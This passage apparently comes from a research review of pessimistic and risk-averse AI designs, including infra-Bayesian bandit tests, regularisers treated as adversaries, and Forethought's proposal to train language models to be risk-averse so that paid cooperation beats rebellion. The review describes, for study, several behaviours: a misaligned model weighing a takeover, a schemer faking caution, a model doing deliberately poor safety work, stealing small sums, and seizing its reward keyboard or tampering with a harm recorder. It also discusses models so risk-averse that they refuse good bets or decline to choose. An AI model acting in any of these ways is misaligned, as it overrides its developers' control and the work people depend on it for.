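In the first test with ambiguity, each of two arms pays either 1 or nothing. The chance of winning is between 30% and 70% for arm 1 and between 40% and 80% for arm 2, and it can change on every turn in ways the agent can't predict. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which wins at least 40% of the time on average. At worst, it earns an average of 0.3 less per turn than the best choice would, because arm 1 could be at 70% while arm 2 is at 40%. An agent that always picked arm 1 could fall short by 0.5 per turn.

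The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme case, so some of them picked arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also pick arm 2. The test shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can act on ranges of probabilities without a prior, but it doesn't show that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

#### Newcomb's problem

The next test was a version of Newcomb's problem. One box always contains $1. A second box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the second box is worth 10a dollars on average, and taking both is worth 10(1 − a) + 1 dollars. Taking only the second box is therefore better when a is above 55%. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent always chose the better policy when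 the two differed in value.

The agent succeeded here because it evaluates whole policies and knows that the contents of the box depend on its policy. Worst-case beliefs had little to do with this result, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left nothing for it to learn or for its adversary to choose.

#### The trap bandit

The third test comes closest to a real safety problem. One arm has a 70% chance of paying 1 and the other has a 30% chance, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000, while in a safe world it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. Regret is how much less the agent earns, on average, than it would if it knew everything about the world and followed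 the best policy.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as one with the right prior. But when nearly all the worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian with the right prior, because it kept choosing the arm that paid less.

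These figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses about 9.6 in reward on average, while each pull of the lower-reward arm in a safe world loses 0.4. If the agent had to choose one arm for good, avoiding the higher-reward arm would be right when more than 4% of worlds were risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to know what share of worlds are risky, but anyone deciding whether to use it would want at least a rough estimate.

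All three problems have only two options and don't require planning across a sequence of changing situations. The agent can handle only a small number of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to time. They have shown that it is possible to build an infra-Bayesian agent, but not yet that the approach works in an environment too complicated for an ordinary Bayesian to model.

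### When the adversary changes the rewards

An agent can also be wrong about what its actions are worth. Developers often train an agent with a regulariser, which subtracts a penalty from its reward when it strays from a reference policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that this penalty has the same effect as an adversary that changes the rewards. The 2014 paper that described an "imaginary adversary" made a similar argument for single choices, which the 2022 paper extends to many steps.

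Let π₀(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy, π(a) its probability under the agent's policy, and η the price of each unit of relative entropy between them. The agent maximises its expected reward minus η D(π‖π₀). In each situation, the adversary may reduce the reward of action a by any amount Δ(a), or raise it if Δ(a) is negative, as long as

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/η) ≤ 1.

The adversary does the most damage by subtracting Δ(a) = η ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) from the reward for each action a. This lowers the reward for actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for actions that the agent takes less often.

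Suppose a purchasing agent expects an order from supplier A to earn $10 and one from supplier B to earn $8. The reference policy picks each half the time, and η is $2. The agent's best policy picks A 73.1% of the time. Against this policy, the adversary takes $0.76 from A and adds $1.24 to B, so both are worth $9.24 and the agent is indifferent between them. That amount is also the value of the agent's original objective, expected reward minus the penalty. The policy earns at least $9.24 on average under any change in rewards that the constraint allows.

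The constraint limits this protection. If B's reward stays at $8, the adversary can't reduce A's reward. However much it raises B's reward, it can't reduce A's by more than η ln 2, or $1.39. In general, it can reduce an action's reward by at most η ln(1/π₀(a)), so the agent is protected against larger reductions for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If the reference policy picked A only 1% of the time, the adversary could reduce A's reward by up to $9.21.

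Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the many-step version with a small grid in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A high η makes the agent robust to larger changes of this kind, but its regularised objective has a lower value. With a low η, the agent heads almost straight for the pill and has little protection against such changes.

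This adversary never changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes. If the purchasing agent underestimates the chance that A will go bankrupt, the regulariser helps only when that mistake has the same effect as a permitted change in reward.

### Which mistakes each design covers

| Design | What the pessimism applies to | Mistake it guards against | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | which probable world-model is true | trusting the most probable model when another is right | a world that none of the models describes |
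| Ebtekar and Cohen | one belief that allows a reward of −L | causing a simple kind of event for the first time | events too complicated for the chosen L, and unsafe mentors |
| Bengio and colleagues | which plausible theory predicts harm | underestimating the danger of a proposed action | harm that no plausible theory predicts |
| Aryal and colleagues | whatever the agent treats as ambiguous | relying on a probability that has no good basis | anything outside the ranges the designer allows |
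| Brekelmans and colleagues | the reward for each action | limited errors in the rewards | wrong predictions about what actions lead to |

Errors about the world can't always be separated from errors about rewards. A world-model can also predict rewards, so an adversary that picks a model can exploit doubt about what the rewards depend on. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operators type in its rewards at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever someone types, while in another it measures how satisfied the operators are. The models make the same predictions as long as the operators type honestly, but different predictions about what would happen if the agent seized the keyboard.

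An ordinary Bayesian agent might try an action to find out which of two models is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect a low reward from that action, because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and warn against relying on it.

Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a system that records harm. While the recorder works, the theory that it reports real harm and the theory that harm is whatever it reports fit the data equally well. With a small enough k, both will very likely stay on the list of plausible theories until the recorder first fails. If tampering with the recorder is harmful under the theory about real harm, the check can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false record would count as evidence against that theory.

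## What would a language model trained to be risk-averse be assuming?

The designs in the previous section make an agent pessimistic about the world. In Forethought's proposal, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend changing a language model's preferences instead, by training it towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over its own money, computing power and other resources. By the entropic formula, such a model chooses as if an adversary had reweighted its beliefs. This section works out what those beliefs would be when the gamble is a rebellion against the model's developers.

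### The price of cooperation

Suppose a misaligned model wants as many paperclips as possible. It gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and it will have nothing if it fails. If it values every unit of resources equally, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive, and it might well not believe them.

A risk-averse model would accept far less. Let its utility be 1 − exp(−λw), where w is its wealth in dollars and λ is 0.01. A successful rebellion then has a utility of almost 1 however large the prize, so a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.5. If the model thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

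0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to exceed 100 ln 51, or about $393. Forethought gives $394, which is roughly 10 cents a day if the model discounts future money at 10% a year.

Some payment will be enough whenever the model thinks the developers are more likely to pay than its rebellion is to succeed. If it were 90% sure of being paid, $81 would be enough, but if it were only 50% sure, no sum would be. The required payment also depends on λ, and rises to about $3.9 million when λ is 0.000001. Forethought thinks that could still be an affordable price for a very capable worker.

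### Why constant absolute risk aversion?

CARA utility has an upper limit, so a bigger prize can't always make up for a lower chance of winning it. A CARA model's caution also doesn't depend on its wealth, so it won't take bigger risks as its pay accumulates. This makes training easier, because the trainer can tell which gamble the model should choose without knowing how much wealth the model assumes it has.

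Forethought's last argument is that a sophisticated model would have little reason to abandon this attitude. CARA obeys the axioms of expected utility, so the usual schemes for extracting money from inconsistent agents don't work on it. Repeating a bet doesn't change a CARA agent's mind either. It values a batch of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values, so if it dislikes each one, it also dislikes the batch. The factory agent that used static CVaR, by contrast, refused a single run but accepted 100.

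Forethought concedes that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. But the deal can work even if the model's attitude to risk doesn't seem sensible to us.

### What the adversary does to a rebellion

We can apply the entropic formula to this example. The calculation follows from the utility function, though it is not part of Forethought's argument.

| Option | Chance of nothing, model's estimate | Chance of nothing, adversary's odds | Expected payoff at those odds | Penalty | Value |
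|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel for a vast prize | 50% | almost 100% | about $0 | $69.31 | $69.31 |
| 51% chance of $394 | 49% | 98% | $7.82 | $61.51 | $69.33 |
| 51% chance of $1,000 | 49% | 99.995% | $0.05 | $71.28 | $71.33 |

The adversary makes it almost certain both that rebellion fails and that the developers break their promise. With a payment of $1,000, neither option has much expected payoff left, so the penalties almost entirely determine the ranking. The penalty for putting all the weight on getting nothing is $69.31 when that outcome has a probability of 50%, and $71.33 when the probability is 49%. In effect, the model picks whichever option is less likely to leave it with nothing.

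The adversary's odds depend on the size of the prize. As long as the model's own estimate stayed at 50%, these odds would be the same whether the developers' security was good or bad, so they are not a forecast that rebellion will fail.

Suppose the model comes to think that rebellion has a 52% chance of success. Rebelling is now worth $73.40 to it, more than any payment it has a 51% chance of receiving, so it rebels, even though the adversary's reweighted odds still make failure almost certain. The developers' safety depends on the model's reference beliefs about rebellion and payment, and developers who mistook the reweighted odds for those beliefs could be badly misled. A fixed pessimist that sincerely expected to fail would be safe for a different reason, and would stop being safe if it found good evidence that it could succeed.

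### Two training experiments

Researchers also use "risk-averse training" to mean training that concentrates on a model's worst outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this by applying CVaR to the reward the model earns in training. The adversary is part of the training objective, so the method makes harmful outputs rarer without necessarily making the model cautious about money or anything else.

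Zhang and colleagues tested whether caution about resources, learned at low stakes, carries over to enormous stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes gambles and then offered it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. The best results, around 70%, came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, and from a version of it that includes questions with tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reached 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran reached 39%.

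The learned caution carried over, at least partly, across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough to be a failsafe. If ten copies of a model each had an independent 70% chance of cooperating, the chance of all ten cooperating would be under 3%.

Arav Dhoot and colleagues tried a less direct method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote first-person constitutions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model, with a constitution in its prompt, served as a teacher. Another copy learned to respond as the teacher would to 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. None of the situations used the benchmark's format, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities.

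The table shows the best of twelve constitutions for each model. "Cooperates" is the average over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last two columns come from a separate test for over-caution, where the wrong option is one a model ten times as risk-averse would choose.

| Model | Cooperates, before training | After training | Teacher | Avoids over-caution, before training | After training |
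|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 59.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 82.0% | 61.5% |

All four models could play a risk-averse character when the constitution was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models fully took on that character through training. Across twelve differently worded constitutions, Gemma-4-31B's cooperation rate ranged from 45% to 90.5%. Statements about what the model is like worked better than procedures for it to follow. Dhoot and colleagues chose each best constitution using the same scores they report, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

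Gemma-4-31B improved most but also became much more likely to refuse good bets. This increase was avoidable, because after fine-tuning on benchmark questions, including ties, the same model had a cooperation rate of 88.6% and avoided over-caution 98.5% of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format, for instance by describing probabilities in words or asking the model to act through a software tool. The best character-trained Qwen models then made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on the benchmark. On the Gemma models, benchmark training did as well as character training or better.

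General knowledge scores hardly changed, but all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. That could make some deals more expensive. Forethought suggests paying for certain work years later, once people can judge its quality, and calculates that with a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 offer would have to grow to $633 if payment took five years. If training raised the rate to 50%, the developers would have to offer about $3,000.

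### What small gambles can't reveal

The entropic adversary grows stronger with the stakes. At λ = 0.01, it multiplies the odds of getting nothing by about 2.7 when the prize is $100, and by a number with more than 4,000 digits when the prize is $1 million. Choices between small gambles therefore show the adversary's effect only when it is weak.

A second model could have an adversary that faces the same penalty but can't cut any outcome's probability to less than 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. If all the payoffs in a gamble lie within $100 of each other, the first adversary never goes below that limit either. The two models therefore make the same choices among all such gambles, and testing them on these gambles can't distinguish them. But suppose both are offered a rebellion with a 50% chance of winning $1 billion. The second adversary must leave at least an 18% chance of success,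 so the second model values the rebellion at more than $180 million, while the first values it at $69.31.

Both training studies tested models directly on large prizes, which rules out many models of the second kind. But the questions are hypothetical, and a model may answer them by applying a formula. The worked answers in supervised training calculate CARA utilities explicitly, and the constitutions include an instruction to write out the same calculation. The formula works at any scale, so a high score may show only that the model recognises when to use it. Forethought acknowledges that a model could be risk-averse at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when it considers rebellion.

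Forethought's most ambitious proposal, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, tries to close this gap. Developers would pay the model real resources during ordinary training, setting each payment so that the model's utility rises in proportion to its training reward. They wouldn't need to know what odds the model assigns. However, reward and utility would always favour the same behaviour, so training couldn't distinguish a model motivated by the payments from one motivated only by the reward.

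A model with hidden ambitions might also imitate caution until its developers trusted it. Forethought hopes that risk aversion is simple enough for models to learn before they can scheme, and cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from a single pass over 32 examples. The experiment shows how quickly a model can learn the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour would persist if the model had a real chance to take over.

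### How current models treat risk and ambiguity

Without special training, language models have been moving away from the attitude Forethought recommends. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens, as an expected-value maximiser would if it thought the chance of winning was 38%. The valuation rose to 9.29 tokens for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, probably because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a risk-neutral model could choose either option when the sure amount was 10. They attribute the trend to newer models calculating expected values more often. Some of these models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were surprisingly insensitive to the stakes and even to legal constraints.

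Anthropic's models were the exception. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Opus 5's valuation changed by as much as 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, while the other three models in that comparison were unaffected. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that models may be moving toward opposite extremes, with some too cautious to be useful and others persistently risk-neutral.

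All of these gambles had even odds, and the price an agent puts on a coin toss is weak evidence of how it treats rare disasters. Mikaelson and colleagues recommend testing unlikely but extreme outcomes next. They also caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict whether it will break rules when it works as an agent.

A model can be neutral towards risk yet averse to ambiguity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning switched on. When told the odds, it stayed close to maximising expected value, with almost no distortion of the stated probabilities and little extra dislike of losses. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance.

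We would expect this if the model had an adversary that could change only the unknown odds. But a model that thinks both bets have an even chance might break the tie with a very slight preference. Its matching probability, the known chance of winning that it finds as good as the unknown bet, would show how much it was willing to give up.

Tak and colleagues also found that a prompt could change the model's attitude to risk. When they asked it to act as if it felt even mild fear, it stopped gambling altogether. A prompt for anger made it take some gambles that were worth less on average than the sure amount on offer. A failsafe based on risk aversion would have to withstand prompts like these.

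### Whose attitude to risk should an agent have?

Mikaelson and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Hayley Clatterbuck and others, argue that an agent should have whatever attitude to risk best serves its user's goals.

Forethought says the model should be risk-averse only about its own resources. A model that applied λ = 0.01 to its user's money would sell a 99% chance of $1 million for $461.

Developers could design the model's pay so that the model handles the user's money differently from its own, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their own wealth. Suppose the model manages an investment that may earn up to $1 million, and the user cares only about the average profit. The developers pay the model −100 ln(1 − profit/$2,000,000) dollars, which is $28.77 for a profit of $500,000 and $69.31 for a profit of $1 million. The model's utility from each payment equals the profit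 divided by $2 million, so it is indifferent between a certain $500,000 for the user and an even chance of $1 million or nothing, just as the user is.

Training may not keep the two kinds of caution separate. Under the constitutions that Dhoot and colleagues used, the model is supposed to follow a user's risk preferences. Yet with the constitution that worked best for Gemma-4-12B, the model made the CARA choice with a user's money 57% of the time, up from 23% before training. This counts as success on the benchmark, but not for a user who wanted the highest average return. The increase was much smaller for Gemma-4-31B, from 21% to 26%.

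### Has training changed the model's preferences or its beliefs?

Forethought argues that training is more likely to change what a model values than what it believes. If a model values every paperclip equally, knows that each dollar buys one more paperclip, and chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best, it will be risk-neutral about dollars. Training can make it risk-averse only by changing its values, giving it false beliefs about what dollars can buy, or making it choose irrationally. False beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance on other training tasks, so Forethought expects the values to change.

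This argument is weaker against false beliefs that affect only the training gambles. A model could come to believe that the chances of winning given in questions about prizes tend to be too high, without being penalized on its coding tasks. Its choices might then look the same as those of a model that had become risk-averse.

None of the results above settles the matter. The cooperation rates in both training studies measure what the models chose. Dhoot and colleagues also tested knowledge, decision theory and various behavioural tendencies, but not the accuracy of the models' forecasts. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate attitudes to risk from the usefulness of larger amounts. Tak and colleagues came closer by fitting separate curves for how the model weighted probabilities and how it valued money. Prompts meant to induce fear changed the shape of both curves.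 But the prompt stated the probabilities, so a low weight on winning could mean that the model disbelieved them or that it gave good outcomes lower priority.

A better test would ask for forecasts, before and after training, on questions whose answers we can check, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. Suppose we pick cases where the untrained model gives the code a 50% chance of passing, and about half of the code does pass. We ask the trained model for its forecast first when it has nothing at stake, then when it will earn $100 if the code passes, and then when it will earn $1,000. We don't reward it for accuracy, because that would turn the forecast into another gamble. The table shows the chance of failure it should report, using 73% as an example of a fixed pessimistic belief.

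| What training changed | Nothing at stake | $100 if the code passes | $1,000 if the code passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A fixed belief, tilted towards failure | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Forecasts that include the adversary's reweighting | 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% |

As a further check, we could move the $100 prize to the case in which the code fails. The fixed pessimist would still report 73%, but the forecast in the last row would drop to 27%. We would also need a control model that had gone through similar training without any content about risk, in case the training itself disturbed the forecasts. Dhoot and colleagues already have one, which they trained to play a character who looks after a small mineral museum.

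The same test could help explain why Gemma-4-12B became more cautious with a user's money. If its forecasts stayed accurate, it was probably applying its own caution too widely. If they became too pessimistic, the user was getting bad information as well as cautious advice.

### Objections to the proposal

The clearest limit is that no payment will stop a very capable model if it thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with less capable models first, paying them to reveal misalignment or to help make their successors safe. In the online discussion of Forethought's proposal, a defender calculated that a model with a salary worth $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. This assumes the model is sure it will be paid. If it thought its developers were only 90% likely to pay, the threshold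 would fall to about 90%.

Some critics worry that cautious models would wait until they were strong enough to win. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the plan would remove "warning shots", failed attempts that alert people to the danger. The reply was that a paid model could provide similar evidence without the damage. A critic in the Forethought discussion doubted that people would take such evidence as seriously as a failed takeover, and also feared that the most cautious schemers might be too wary to accept deals at all. He still thought risk aversion would probably be good if developers could achieve it. Waiting for warning shots is also risky, because a model that tries to take over might succeed.

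Outsiders could also make offers. A model that thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers will turn down a 50% chance of any amount, however large, from anyone else, so outsiders can't make up for poor credibility with a bigger bribe. Threats are a harder problem, because CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. At λ = 0.01, the model would pay up to $540 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, while a risk-neutral model would pay $10. Replies in the Forethought discussion point out that developers can watch the model more closely than outsiders can, and that any message from an outsider might be a test. This makes threats less credible, but the model could still give in to an unlikely threat if the loss were large enough.

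Forethought gives an extreme example of this sensitivity to losses. A CARA model that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, because the adversary's reweighting turns that chance into almost a certainty. Such a model might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. Forethought replies that the model could use its pay to soften a disaster. A model that is 90% sure it could do this will obey even when obeying makes a disaster about ten times as likely. But a very small risk can easily grow by a factor of 1,000, so Forethought advises against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare.

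A model can also be so risk-averse that it steals small sums. In Forethought's example, a model can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates at λ = 0.01 but steals if λ is above about 0.07. Even at λ = 0.01, it would steal if it could get more than about $70. The best remedy is for developers to make their payments more reliable. If the model were 90% sure of getting the $394, then at λ = 0.01 it would steal only if it could get more than about $222.

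The last objection is that a model working for pay will do only as much as its employers can check. Forethought argues that payment can help here, because a misaligned model may deliberately do poor work on tasks that would make rebellion harder. Suppose doing a task well would cut the model's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral model would need to be paid almost 2% of the universe to do it well, whereas the CARA model would need $1.99.

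This works only if someone can recognise good work, and people often can't when the work is AI safety research. Forethought suggests auditing samples of the work, having another model criticise it, or delaying payment until people can evaluate it. Each of these succeeds only if the model thinks it is more likely to be paid for good work than to get away with bad work or succeed in a rebellion.
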